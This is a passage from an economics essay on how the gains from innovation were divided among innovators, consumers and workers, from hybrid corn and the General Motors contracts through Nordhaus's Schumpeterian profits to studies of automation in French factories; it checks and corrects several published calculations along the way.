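Griliches measured the benefit of hybrid corn by estimating what society would lose without it. Easter and Norton explain that he used two extreme assumptions about supply. For example, farmers might sell 100 million bushels at $1.00 each, using hybrids that yield 15 percent more than ordinary seed. If farmers can expand or cut production at a constant cost per bushel, losing hybrids raises the price to $1.15. Buyers then take about 87 million bushels and lose about $14 million of consumer surplus. If farmers instead plant the same land whatever the price, the harvest falls to 87 million bushels. The missing corn was worth about $14 million to buyers, so the loss is the same under both assumptions.

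The example assumes, as Griliches's formulas did, that a 1 percent rise in price cuts purchases by about 1 percent. Farmers then take in $100 million with or without hybrids, and buyers get the whole gain. Because this split follows from the assumption, the method is much better for measuring the size of the gain than for showing who received it. The price estimates in Easter and Norton are better evidence that most of the gain reached consumers.

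Moser (2021), in *Introduction*, a survey of farm innovation, reports that Griliches compared the benefits with the money spent on research, most of it public, and found a return of around 40 percent a year. Rao, Hurley and Pardey (2017), in *Recalibrating the Reported Returns to Agricultural R&D*, quote his objection to expressing the return this way: it valued a dollar spent in 1910 at $2,300 in 1933, the result of compounding 40 percent over 23 years. No other investment would have paid that much. When Rao and colleagues recalculated 2,208 published returns on farm research, assuming that money could earn 10 percent elsewhere, the median fell from 38 to about 17 percent a year, which still made research a very good investment.

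Berlan and Lewontin (1986), in *The political economy of hybrid corn*, dispute both the size of the gain and who received it. They note that hybrids had an advantage of only 7 to 11 percent in early Iowa trials, and that wheat yields grew faster than corn yields between 1937 and 1945 without any hybrids. The wheat comparison is weak because it starts just after severe droughts, which may have reduced wheat yields more than corn yields. But the lower trial figures would cut the benefit in the example by about a quarter to a half.

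Berlan and Lewontin's account of the seed companies is more persuasive. Seed saved from a hybrid crop yields much less, so farmers have to buy new seed every year. They suppose that replanting saved seed would reduce a farmer's harvest by 8 bushels an acre. A bushel of seed planted seven acres, so a farmer would pay up to the value of 56 bushels of grain for it, regardless of what the seed cost to produce. By the mid-1980s seed corn sold for $70 to $80 a bushel and cost about $15 to produce. The difference also paid for advertising, sales staff and research, so not all of it was excess profit. Still, the seed companies could keep part of the gain while the farms that used their product earned ordinary returns.

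Patents and other legal protection later strengthened the seed makers' position. In *Valuing Product Innovation*, Ciliberto, Moschini and Perry estimate that genetically engineered corn and soybeans created $5.18 billion of surplus a year in the United States between 2007 and 2011, and that seed manufacturers took 56 percent of it. A tax on farmers' profits would not have applied to the manufacturers' share.

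### Leaving the land

Peterson reports that American farm output rose by 119 percent between 1930 and 1975, while total inputs rose by only 8 percent. Machinery, fuel and chemicals replaced people. During the peak years of the 1950s and 1960s, a million people a year left farming, and by 1978 only about 5 percent of Americans lived on farms. Peterson's figures combine tractors with seed, fertilizer and other inputs, so they don't show how many people tractors alone displaced.

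Consumers gained a great deal. Americans spent about 16 percent of their income on food by then, compared with about 85 percent two centuries earlier. Peterson notes that poorer families gained most relative to their income. A 10 percent fall in food prices is worth 4 percent of income to a family that spends 40 percent of its income on food, but only 1 percent to a family that spends 10 percent.

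Peterson counts the departure of farm workers as a second gain, because they went on to produce houses, cars, appliances, education and medical care. They left because rising productivity had pushed farm incomes below what other jobs paid, so many had little choice. Easter and Norton describe a study in which Tweeten and Hines estimated how much lower national income would be if the same share of the population still farmed as in 1910 and the extra farmers earned farm incomes. All of the gain in such a calculation comes from the better-paid work people found elsewhere.

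### The General Motors contracts

Factory workers' pay kept up with productivity much better than farmers' incomes did. According to the Economic Policy Institute, output per hour in the United States rose by about 97 percent between 1948 and 1973, and the real hourly pay of production and nonsupervisory workers rose by about 91 percent. These are annual rates of roughly 2.7 and 2.6 percent.

Some unions wrote this link into their contracts. In 1948, Time magazine reported, General Motors gave members of the United Automobile Workers (UAW) 11 cents more an hour and promised another 3 cents after a year. It also agreed to adjust wages every quarter, up or down, with the cost of living. The 1950 contract ran for five years and raised pay by 4 cents an hour each year on top of the cost-of-living clause. According to the labour journalist Widick (1950), Emil Mazey, the union's secretary-treasurer,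 told members that the clause would protect them if prices rose and that the yearly raise would continue through a depression. "We are insured either way," he said. Delegates were suspicious at first because the leaders had announced the deal before anyone could study it.

Under the two clauses, a worker earning $1.60 an hour would get 8 cents to keep up with 5 percent inflation, plus the 4-cent raise. Real pay would rise by about 2.4 percent. If national output per hour grew at the same rate and relative prices didn't change, labour's share of income would stay the same.

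In return, the union stopped seeking a voice in production and investment decisions. The encyclopedia article *General Motors-United Auto Workers Landmark Contracts* says the UAW now confined its demands to wages and benefits, including pensions and health insurance. *Fortune* magazine called the bargain the "Treaty of Detroit". Other employers soon signed similar contracts. The yearly raise rose to 5 cents in 1953, according to the heritage group MotorCities, and the Detroit Free Press reported a later increase to 6 cents or 2.5 percent, whichever was higher. The 2.5 percent raise was higher for anyone earning over $2.40 an hour.

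Unlike the cotton mills of 1800, General Motors had only a few large rivals, so it had excess profit to share with its workers. Once its rivals signed similar contracts, the companies could also pass some of the cost on to car buyers. Some of the workers' gain was therefore a worker rent paid for by other consumers.

These contracts make the period look more comfortable than it was. *Detroit Autoworkers' Elusive Postwar Boom*, by Bunk, notes that Chrysler workers got their 1950 contract only after a 104-day strike that left nearly 100,000 people in severe hardship. A good hourly rate did little for workers who were on strike or laid off. Unions represented only about a third of American workers at their peak, so bargaining alone can't explain why pay rose across the economy. Employers without unions also had to compete for staff.

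### Cheaper goods and more jobs

Employers competed for workers partly because productive industries could keep growing. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, studied why productivity created factory jobs for generations and later destroyed them. In Bessen's model an industry needs

workers = quantity sold ÷ output per worker.

If output per worker rises by 1 percent and competition makes firms pass the saving on to buyers, the price falls by about 1 percent. Sales then rise by about ε percent, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, so employment changes by about ε − 1 percent. Employment grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

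| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

*Bessen's rough estimates for the United States.*

A 1 percent gain in productivity would have raised cotton employment by about 1.1 percent at the 1810 elasticity of demand, but cut it by almost 1 percent at the 1995 elasticity. Bessen attributes the change to how people used cloth. When it was expensive, most people owned little of it, and each price cut let them buy another shirt or their first curtains. Once they had enough, cheaper cloth hardly changed what they bought. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour.

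Demand also explains much of the difference between mills and farms. Labour productivity in growing corn, oats and wheat rose by about 2.3 to 2.6 percent a year in the later nineteenth century, not far behind the 3 percent in cotton and steel. But farming's share of employment fell, while mill and steel jobs multiplied.

Bessen's model fits a century or more of consumption data almost perfectly, but many curves would fit, since consumption and productivity both rose for most of that time. The model also leaves out imports, which help explain why textile jobs after 1995 and steel jobs after 1982 fell faster than it predicts. Even without the model, the employment figures clearly show the change from growth to decline. American makers of woven cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011.

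More jobs don't guarantee higher pay. British hand-loom weavers' wages collapsed while their trade was still growing, because newcomers kept entering it. Postwar American factories also drew on many people leaving farms, but many of those factories had unions, and other industries were hiring too. Employment in carmaking peaked nearly a century after employment in textiles, so workers could usually find a growing industry to move into.

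### New kinds of work

Some of those industries had barely existed a generation before. Hardly anyone built or repaired cars in 1900, but the cheap cars that followed Ford's assembly line of 1913 created work in garages, filling stations and road building as well as in factories. This new work adds to the demand for labour even after people have all the cloth or food they want. It can also raise labour's share of income if people, rather than machines, do the new tasks.

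Machines rarely took over whole occupations. Bessen followed the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census up to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared mainly because of automation. Others disappeared because customers no longer wanted the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because a new technology made the work obsolete, as with telegraph operators. In most jobs, machines did some of the tasks and people kept the rest. An occupation counted as surviving even if it had lost most of its workers.

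### What depended on needing workers

The strike put pressure on Chrysler because the company could not build cars without its workers. If machines could do every job in the plant, a strike would cost the owner nothing. Partial automation has a less certain effect, since a few workers who can't be replaced may be able to stop the whole plant and bargain for more than before. A cost-of-living clause also applies only while workers are paid a wage, and a company that no longer needed workers would have no reason to renew the contract.

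Cheaper goods likewise create jobs only if making them still takes labour. Bessen writes that once machines replace people completely in an occupation, demand for the product no longer affects employment there. If machines did all the weaving, people could buy more cloth without anyone being hired to weave it. New industries would employ people only where they could do some of the work better or more cheaply than machines. Farm workers in the 1950s could move to factories and offices because the work there still required people as well as machines.

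Consumers gained from cheap food whether or not farms needed workers, although families needed an income from some source to buy it. Landowners can also collect rent when nobody needs workers. The landowners George described charged rent to people who worked on their sites, but they could charge the owners of machines just as well.

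## Computers and what innovators kept, 1950 to 2004

Computing power became cheaper much faster than yarn or corn had. Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1994), in *The Three Faces of IT Value*, used a price series in which the cost of a given amount of computing halved between 1988 and 1992. The price of 40-count cotton yarn took about 14 years to halve at its average pace from the 1780s to the 1820s. Computer makers clearly passed on much of their saving, but many of their customers were other businesses, and some of these, such as banks, don't produce physical goods that can be counted. If a bank uses a computer to clear more cheques with fewer mistakes, official statistics may show no extra output.

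### Mainframes in banks and insurance companies

Bresnahan (1986), in *Measuring the Spillovers from Technical Advance*, avoided this problem by estimating what banks, insurers and other financial firms were willing to pay for mainframes, the large central computers of the time. Suppose these firms buy 1,000 units of computing at $100 each, and the price then falls to $50. They save $50,000 on the original 1,000 units and gain further consumer surplus on any extra units they buy. The total gain is about $69,000 if the price elasticity of demand is 1, and $100,000 if it is 2.

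Griliches (1998) explains in *The Search for R&D Spillovers* that Bresnahan took the fall in computer prices from earlier studies, assumed an elasticity of demand, and found a very large gain that computer manufacturers did not capture. The size of the gain depends on the assumed elasticity, but in one example buyers gain $50,000 even if they buy no extra computers. Griliches attributes the manufacturers' small share to intense competition among them.

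Estimates based on falling prices alone may also understate what some buyers gained and overstate what others did. Greenstein (1996), in *From Superminis to Supercomputers*, points out that the mainframes of the 1970s could do things that earlier machines could not do at any price, such as searching a large database while a customer waited. Two computers of half the size could not always replace one big one. But some buyers couldn't make full use of a faster machine until their software and other equipment caught up.

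Bresnahan's method also doesn't show whether the banks kept the gain as profit or passed it on to their customers.

### Three tests on the same firms

Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1996), in *Productivity without Profit?*, used data on 370 large firms to test whether computers had raised output, raised profits and created value for consumers. Their 1994 version, which used 1988 to 1992 data on 367 firms, sets out these three tests.

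For the first test, they estimated how a firm's value added depends on its computers (C), other capital (K) and labour (L):

value added = A × C^0.031 × K^0.228 × L^0.686,

where A allows for differences between years and sectors. A firm with 1 percent more computers had about 0.031 percent more value added. Computers were worth only about 3.5 percent of a year's value added, so an extra dollar of computers went with about 87 cents of extra value added a year. An extra dollar of other capital went with about 9 cents.

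Computers go out of date quickly, so much of the 87 cents had to pay for replacing them. The return was still positive after Hitt and Brynjolfsson allowed for costs of 34 percent a year, but their estimate may be too high. Firms that expect good sales may buy more computers, in which case expected sales would explain part of the link between computers and output. In *Beyond Computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt find that the value of computers depends heavily on investment in reorganizing the firm, so some of the measured return on computers may be a return on that investment.

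The second test compared computer spending with profits. Firms with more computers did not earn a detectably higher return on their assets or on shareholders' equity. Their shareholders earned slightly less in 1990, with no clear difference in the other four years.

For the third test, Hitt and Brynjolfsson used a formula from Bresnahan's work:

yearly gain = computers' share of value added × ln(old price ÷ new price) × value added.

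The share is the average of the two years. For 1990 it was 2.69 percent, the logarithm of the price ratio was about 0.18, and value added, held at its 1992 level, was $848.5 billion. Multiplying the three gives a gain of $4.1 billion. By 1992 the yearly gain had risen to $7.5 billion, mainly because firms had bought many more computers.

The formula measures what cheaper computers were worth to the firms that bought them. Hitt and Brynjolfsson count this as a gain to consumers because firms in a competitive industry pass such savings on. The profit test was too imprecise to check that assumption. If the first test is right, computers should have raised the return on assets by about 0.7 percentage points, but the profit test's standard error was 0.95 points, too large to detect such an effect. The average return on assets was 7.2 percent, so about a tenth of these firms' profits could have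 come from computers undetected.

Case studies give the competitive explanation some support. Hitt and Brynjolfsson cite research on banking which found that computers created a great deal of value but also let in new competitors and pushed prices down. Banks couldn't charge much extra for having cash machines because their competitors could install them too.

*The Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare* estimates that spending on information technology created $50 billion to $70 billion in net value for the country as a whole in 1987, and that such investments create about three times their cost in value for consumers. These estimates also come from the demand for computers, so they are better evidence of the size of the gain than of who received it.

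### A formula for what innovators keep

Nordhaus wanted an estimate that covered all innovation in the American economy, including inventions that had no case studies. He called the excess profit from innovation "Schumpeterian" profit, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who made innovation central to the theory of growth.

In his model, an innovator at first keeps a fraction α of each cost saving. That fraction decays at a rate λ, so after θ years it is αe^(−λθ). With α at 7 percent and λ at 20 percent a year, the innovator keeps about 2.6 percent of the saving after five years and 0.9 percent after ten.

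Innovations keep arriving, so at any moment an industry earns a little from many old ones and more from the latest. Suppose costs fall at a steady rate h. The savings from innovations made θ years ago equal he^(hθ) times today's cost, because costs were higher then and the same percentage cut saved more money. Multiplying this by the fraction the innovators still keep, and adding up over all past years, gives

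(P − C) ÷ C = ∫₀^∞ αh e^(−(λ−h)θ) dθ = αh ÷ (λ − h).

P is the price and C is the cost, including the normal return. The formula works only if the advantage decays faster than costs fall.

Nordhaus's reported profit shares imply that h was about 1.3 percent a year. The margin is then 0.07 × 0.013 ÷ 0.187, or about 0.5 percent, so a product that costs $100 to make sells for about $100.50. Faster progress raises the margin more than proportionally. If α and λ stayed the same, productivity growth of 5 percent a year would give a margin of 2.3 percent, and growth of 10 percent a year would give 7 percent.

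To estimate α, Nordhaus compared productivity growth with property income (the income of capital owners) in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He left out farming because land makes up so much of its capital. If innovators keep a large part of the savings from their innovations, the ratio of property income to costs should rise noticeably when productivity grows faster. With α at 7 percent, a rise in productivity growth from 1 to 2 percent should add only about 0.4 percentage points to that ratio.

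He ran the comparison in eight ways, using yearly figures or ten-year averages and different forms of the equation. The estimates of α ranged from 5.9 to 10.4 percent. When he used output per hour instead of total factor productivity, they ranged more widely, from 4.3 to 12.1 percent.

The formula he prints for half of these estimates mistakenly divides by h instead of λ. Applied as printed to his first result, it would give an α of more than 100 percent. He evidently did not use it, since his table gives 7.8 percent for that result, from a simpler approximation. The correct formula gives 6.8 percent.

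### How Nordhaus reached 2.2 percent

An innovation can keep saving money long after the innovator has lost control of it. Nordhaus therefore compared the present value of the innovator's profits, meaning what those future profits are worth today, with the present value of the whole gain. He assumed that the economy grows by 3 percent a year and discounted future profits at 10 percent a year. Assuming that innovators first capture 7 percent of the gain (α) and that this share shrinks by 20 percent a year (λ), he concluded that they captured 2.2 percent of the total gain.

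The natural way to combine these numbers gives a slightly different answer. Suppose an innovation saves $100 in its first year, and the saving then grows with the economy for ever. Its present value is $100 ÷ (0.10 − 0.03), or $1,429. The innovator starts with $7 a year, and this income grows by 3 percent but decays by 20 percent. Its present value is $7 ÷ (0.10 + 0.20 − 0.03), or $25.93. The innovator's share is

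α(r − g) ÷ (r + λ − g) = 1.8 percent,

where r is the discount rate and g is growth. If the saving does not grow at all, the share is 2.3 percent.

Nordhaus does not say what formula he used, but he may have used an unrounded α. The average of his eight estimates is 8.3 percent, and with that value the formula gives 2.2 percent. But the formula doesn't reproduce his range. He says the estimates in his tables imply shares from 1.3 to 3.3 percent, whereas the formula gives 0.6 to 3.1 percent for the same estimates. Soon after the paper appeared, a writer on the economics site Econlib (2004) also could not follow the calculation and thought a range would be more appropriate than a single figure.

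The missing step matters little for the conclusion, since every version gives a small share. The discount rate matters more. The innovator's share falls to 0.6 percent at a discount rate of 5 percent, which gives much more weight to benefits in the distant future, and rises to 2.6 percent at a rate of 15 percent.

### Testing the estimate

Nordhaus could not estimate the decay rate from his data. He assumed 20 percent a year, partly because of how quickly firms stop paying to renew their patents, and noted that published rates for research and development range from 10 to 25 percent. The table applies other rates to his first set of estimates. The last column uses the formula above.

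| Decay rate λ | Fraction kept at first, α | Innovation profit, percent of output | Share of present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9% | 0.60 | 1.6% |
| 20% | 7.8% | 0.55 | 2.0% |
| 30% | 11.7% | 0.54 | 2.2% |
| 40% | 15.7% | 0.53 | 2.3% |

If innovators' advantage decays faster, they must have kept more at first to earn the profits in the data. These two changes nearly cancel out, so the estimate of innovation profit as a percentage of output is much more reliable than the estimate of α itself.

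A more serious difficulty is that profits and productivity both rise in booms and fall in recessions, whatever innovators are doing. Nordhaus also tried a version of the model that follows profits from year to year, which should have let him estimate the decay rate. That version produced negative decay rates and very different values of α, so he dropped it. The same problem could affect his yearly estimates. Ten-year averages smooth out most booms and recessions, and they give a somewhat higher α of 9 to 10 percent, so the business cycle does not seem to explain why the estimates are above zero.

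The method may also miss lasting profits from innovation. The constant in Nordhaus's equation absorbs any part of property income that does not change with productivity growth. If a firm invented something in 1950 and still earned the same monopoly margin on it in 2000, most of that profit would end up in the constant.

Foreign trade in ideas also makes the share that innovators captured harder to estimate. American firms earn profits abroad from inventions whose productivity gains appear in other countries' statistics, which makes the share look too large. Foreign inventions raise American productivity, but their profits go to foreign firms, which makes the share look too small. Nordhaus could not say which effect was bigger.

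The productivity figures are uncertain. In *Dark Matter*, Young (2025) estimates that official statistics overstate productivity growth in industries that use computers by about 0.3 percentage points for each 1 percent of their spending that goes on computer and electronic inputs. Economists have often suspected the opposite, that the statistics miss much of what computers contribute. If the statistics already overstated growth before 2001, the total gain from innovation was smaller than Nordhaus thought, and the same profits were a larger share of it.

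Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and reached the same overall conclusion.

### Half a percent of output

The 2.2 percent figure is much smaller than the share of income that goes to owners of capital. In the years Nordhaus plots, property income was between about 42 and 52 percent of total costs, while his estimates of innovation profit are between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of output. Nearly all property income came from other sources, including the normal return on buildings, machines and research. When the economy grew, owners invested more and earned a normal return on the larger amount, but the 2.2 percent doesn't include that return.

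Innovation profit came to 3.8 percent of corporate profits over the whole period. Nordhaus also points out that American corporations outside finance earned an average after-tax return of 5.9 percent a year over four decades, close to their cost of capital. Innovation accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of the return on capital. Even if officials could have identified every dollar of innovation profit, a 50 percent tax on it would have raised roughly a quarter of 1 percent of business output a year.

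Individual innovators can keep much more than the average. Nordhaus names drug companies, which have strong patents and appear to capture a substantial fraction of the value of their products. The makers of genetically engineered seed, who captured 56 percent of the surplus, are another example. The average also includes productivity gains from knowledge in the public domain, such as better weather forecasts, which nobody can charge for.

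Successful commercial innovators may keep a much larger share of the gain than the average innovator does. Griliches reports that Edwin Mansfield and colleagues examined 17 innovations, mostly in manufacturing, and found a median annual return of 56 percent to society and 25 percent to the innovator. They counted the research costs of unsuccessful rivals and the profits that competitors lost. An innovator whose return is nearly half of society's has kept far more than 2.2 percent of the gain, even after subtracting a normal return of perhaps 10 percent. But Griliches warns that such case studies concentrate on successes.

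*Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), NBER's summary of Nordhaus's paper, includes an example of an economy in which all innovators are that well protected. They keep half of each saving at first, their advantage decays by 10 percent a year, and productivity grows by 2 percent. Nordhaus's formula then gives a margin of 12.5 percent. The summary gives the margin as 2 percent of sales, which is inconsistent with its next step, where innovation provides half of the return to capital. American profits from 1948 to 2001 had no component that large that rose and fell with productivity growth.

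People often restate the estimate as the public's share. A letter on the blog Cafe Hayek (2018), for example, says that the public captures about 98 percent of the benefits of innovation. Nordhaus draws a similar conclusion, but his data show only that property income rose little when productivity grew faster. In his model, any saving the innovator does not keep lowers the price. In reality, some of it may have gone into higher pay, as it did at General Motors, or into rents that built up too slowly for his method to detect. The evidence that innovators kept little is therefore stronger than the evidence that consumers got the rest.

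### The dot-com boom

In the late 1990s, investors bid up the shares of computer, software and internet companies, many of which had never made a profit. Nordhaus used his model to ask how much of each productivity gain these companies would have needed to keep to justify those prices.

He supposed that the "new economy" made up 5 percent of a $10 trillion economy and that its productivity was growing by 15 percent a year. The sector would add about $75 billion of new surplus in the first year ($500 billion × 0.15) and a similar or larger amount each year after. If the companies kept 90 percent of this surplus and their advantage decayed slowly, their shares would be worth $5.8 trillion more than before productivity growth sped up. The actual rise in the value of their shares between 1995 and 2000 was close to that. If they kept 7 percent, the rise should have been only $410 billion.

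Parts of this calculation are inconsistent or unclear. Nordhaus writes in the main text that companies keep 90 percent in the first case, but in a footnote he writes that they keep half. The $410 billion is almost exactly 7 percent of $5.8 trillion, as if he had calculated the larger figure for companies that kept everything. He also seems to have assumed slow decay for the smaller figure, which would be even lower at his own rate of 20 percent a year. These problems don't close the gap between the two values, which is more than ten to one.

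Nordhaus gave several reasons why internet companies were unlikely to keep even an average share. New firms could enter easily, and established ones could copy them. Toys "R" Us, for example, already stocked toys and could sell them online as eToys did. Nordhaus says both companies were bankrupt by the time he wrote. Information is also expensive to produce but almost free to copy. Twenty years earlier, a rival to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would have needed a huge staff of scholars and editors. By 2004, people could read Microsoft's encyclopedia, Encarta, online for free.

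He also noted that the computer, electrical equipment and information industries together lost about $8 billion in 2000 and kept losing money for the next two years. This is weaker evidence, because young companies often spend heavily before they have many sales, and a recession began in 2001.

Still, the collapse in share prices after March 2000 fits Nordhaus's account. He wrote that American capitalism "grinds Schumpeterian profits into such a fine powder" that they barely appear in national statistics. The title of his 2005 paper suggests an alchemist who expects to get rich by making gold but forgets that plentiful gold would be cheap. Investors who expected a whole industry to keep its productivity gains lost a lot of money, though those who held on to a survivor such as Amazon did very well. Nordhaus's data end in 2001, so they miss much of the rise in markups that economists have since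 measured.

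## Robots and software at work, 1980 to 2020

Nordhaus used national totals, so he could estimate what innovators kept but not how customers and workers divided the rest. In *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023) used the accounts, payroll and foreign trade records of manufacturing firms across France to study prices, profits, pay and jobs together from 1995 to 2017. Firms that invested in more machinery sold more, charged less, earned more profit and employed more people, while hourly pay at these firms stayed about the same.

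### Measuring automation in French factories

Robots account for less than 0.3 percent of spending on equipment, and carmakers buy about half of those that France imports. Aghion and colleagues therefore start with a much broader measure, the value of industrial machines and tools on each firm's balance sheet. This measure leaves out vehicles, office equipment and computers, so the French results are about factory machines and offer little evidence on software. The researchers also use three narrower measures: imports of automatic machinery such as conveyors and computer-controlled machine tools, imports of robots alone, and the electricity that production motors consume.

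They first looked at firms whose machinery grew unusually fast in a single year, typically more than doubling in value. Compared with other firms in the same industry, these firms had about 22 percent more workers soon afterwards and about 49 percent more after ten years. Employment of high-, medium- and low-skill workers rose at similar rates. However, these gains are relative to other firms. Between 1995 and 2017, the number of low-skill workers fell by about a third even at the firms that had invested most in the late 1990s, and by about 45 percent at the others.

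A firm that expects more orders may buy machines and hire staff at the same time, so this comparison can't prove that the machines caused the hiring. This is why Aghion and colleagues relied on changes at foreign machine makers, as mentioned earlier. They recorded where each firm bought its imported machines in 1996–2000, and then measured how much of the same machinery other European countries bought from those sources in later years. If German machines gain ground across Europe, they have probably become better or cheaper, and French firms that already buy them should benefit most. For each firm,

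expected boost = sum over sources of (source's share of the firm's early machine imports × source's later growth),

where growth is (later sales − earlier sales) ÷ (later sales + earlier sales).

Suppose one French firm used to buy 80 percent of its imported machines from Germany and 20 percent from Italy, and another did the reverse. Sales of the German machines to the rest of Europe then rise from €100 million to €150 million, a growth figure of 0.2, while Italian sales stay flat. The expected boost is 0.16 for the first firm and 0.04 for the second. If the first firm's machinery then grows by 10 percent more than the second's, and its workforce by 3.6 percent more, the estimated effect of 10 percent more machinery is a 3.6 percent rise in employment.

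| Effect of 10 percent more machinery | Adopting firm | Whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +3.6% | +9% |
| Sales | +3.5 to 3.8% | +8 to 10% |
| Profits | +8 to 11% | +18 to 21%, very imprecise |
| Hourly pay | no clear change | no clear change |
| Labour's share of value added | −2 to −3% | no clear change |
| Prices | −1% (exports) | −1 to −2% |

*Converted from the French estimates. The price figures come from simpler comparisons that do not use the changes at foreign suppliers.*

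If rising demand explained these results, firms with a large expected boost would probably have been growing faster beforehand. Aghion and colleagues found no clear sign of this. The results for whole industries are less dependable than those for firms, because the estimated link with earlier sales growth is more than half as large as the main effect on sales, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

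Some economists who have used the same French data think the broad measure captures ordinary machines, which make workers more useful instead of replacing them. Aghion and colleagues reply that employment also rose after firms imported robots. They add that investment in machinery increased both job creation and job destruction inside firms, as would be expected if machines were taking over tasks, while investment in buildings increased neither.

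### Who got the savings

Buyers received part of the gain as lower prices. The firm-level price data cover only exports, so many of these buyers were abroad. In France, poorer households may have gained somewhat more relative to their incomes, because the industries that use the most machinery sell more to them.

Profits rose by roughly the same percentage as machinery, as they would if the new machines earned the same return as the old ones. Company profits include the normal return on investment, so the increase doesn't show that automation created excess profit for a government to tax. The true increase in profits could be anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 20 percent.

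The 2021 draft by Aghion and colleagues reported no change in labour's share, as did a Cato Institute summary of the 2020 version. The 2023 version reports a fall at adopting firms because it divides pay by value added, which is sales minus purchases from other firms. For example, if a firm has sales of €100, buys €60 of materials and parts, and pays €28 in wages, labour receives 28 percent of sales and 70 percent of the €40 of value added. If new machines let the firm make some of those parts itself, purchases might fall to €57. Labour would still receive 28 percent of sales but only 65 percent of the €43 of value added. In the comparison of firms before and after a large investment, most of the fall in labour's share had faded after eight years.

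Output per worker rose by 2 to 2.5 percent for every 10 percent of extra machinery, but hourly pay did not rise measurably, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than about 1 percent. Workers may still have gained in ways that a comparison of firms can't detect. Firms usually pay new staff the going local wage, and if many firms in a town are hiring, that wage rises for everyone, including people at firms that bought no machines. *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) found that employment and wages rose in the parts of France where manufacturers invested more.

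*Beyond Skills* (Mileni Munari, 2025) examines French firms that imported robots between 2003 and 2019. Pay records show that the gap between high- and low-skill pay widened by about 6 percent after a firm adopted robots, while low-skill wages showed no clear change. Munari also uses a model to estimate that high-skill workers at these firms earned 7 percent more than similar workers at other firms, and low-skill workers 5 percent more.

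The model's gains also depend on Mileni Munari's assumption that adoption raises the relative number of high-skill workers by 0.036, although the paper's own estimates range from 0.013 to 0.023. With 0.013, the estimate from the strictest comparison, the same formulas give high-skill workers a gain of about 1 percent and low-skill workers a loss of about half a percent. These results are much closer to the finding of Aghion and colleagues that average pay hardly changed.

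### How an adopter can hire while its region loses jobs

Two plants in the same region might each employ 100 people to make 1,000 units a year. One buys machines that raise its output per worker from 10 units to 12.5, and it cuts its price. Total sales grow by 5 percent, to 2,100 units, and the plant with the machines now makes 1,500 of them. It needs 120 workers, while its rival needs only 60 to make the other 600 units. The region has lost 20 jobs overall, even though the plant that bought the machines hired 20 people. If the rival were in another country, the region would have gained 20 jobs.

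The French data show the same pattern. A 10 percent increase in one firm's machinery reduced employment at its French competitors by about 0.1 percent. Competitors together employ many more people than any single adopter, so this small percentage loss can offset the adopter's gain. For example, a firm with 200 workers would gain about seven jobs, and competitors with 7,500 workers between them would lose about seven.

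Across whole French industries, the job gains depended on import competition. In industries where it was strong, 10 percent more machinery went with about 4 percent more jobs from 1996 to 2017. In other industries the increase was under 2 percent and could have been zero. Individual adopters grew at about the same rate in both kinds of industry, so the difference arose because adopters facing strong import competition took more of their new business from foreign producers, not because their machines were more effective.

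Aghion and colleagues checked this explanation by asking how readily customers would have to switch to cheaper producers. In their model,

percentage rise in sales = (σ − 1) × percentage fall in price,

where a higher σ means that customers switch more readily. They calculate a σ of 6.25, but seem to have used their estimate for jobs, 0.934, where the formula calls for the one for sales, 0.795. With the correct figure σ is about 5.5. That still fits their explanation, since other researchers find values between about 4 and 7.5 for the same product from different countries. Between different domestic industries the value is closer to 1, and a modest price cut would barely raise sales.

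Bessen found that cheaper goods stop creating jobs once people have enough of them, but a mature industry in one country can still grow by winning customers abroad, though not all countries can do this at once. Aghion and colleagues conclude that a country that discourages automation on its own, for example by taxing robots, may lose jobs to foreign competitors.

Tiedtke (2025), in *Automation, Firm size and Skill Groups*, found that investment in automation created jobs at small Portuguese firms but cut them at larger ones. The investment also favoured less-educated workers in routine jobs over highly skilled ones, the opposite of what most economists expect.

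A growing firm can also replace some of its existing workers. Mileni Munari describes a study in which Bessen and coauthors followed individual workers at Dutch firms after the firms automated. Over five years these workers lost earnings equal to about 9 percent of one year's pay, mostly because some stopped working, often through early retirement. Another Dutch study found that robots reduced the earnings of workers in routine jobs and helped their colleagues, but also hurt workers at competing firms.

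### Robots and whole labour markets

Studies of whole industries and regions count the losses at competing firms as well as the gains at firms that adopt robots. In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour and lowered the prices of the industries' products. Average pay rose slightly. Total employment did not clearly fall, but low-skill workers' share of employment fell.

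Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) found clear losses for workers in the United States. It compared local labour markets from 1990 to 2007, using the spread of robots in European industries to predict which American areas would be most exposed. This method predicts many robots in a carmaking town, for example, and very few in a town of insurance offices. Nationally, allowing for trade between areas, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of adults in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. Losses in the exposed areas were about twice as large, partly because people elsewhere also benefit from the cheaper goods.

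Germany uses many more robots than the United States, but total employment did not fall there. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), by Wolfgang Dauth and coauthors, covers German regions from 1994 to 2014. Regions with more robots lost manufacturing jobs and gained about as many in business services. Factory workers mostly stayed with their employers, often in a different occupation, so the loss came from factories hiring fewer young people. Output per worker rose in these regions, and labour's share of income fell.

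Trade may explain much of the difference between countries, since American adopters mostly take business from one another. Method matters too, because the American and German studies cover only robots, which are better at replacing workers than most of the machinery in the French data. Comparing regions also can't measure benefits that reach every region equally, such as a nationwide fall in car prices, so the American national figures rely on a model as well as on the regional data.

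### How automation raises and lowers pay

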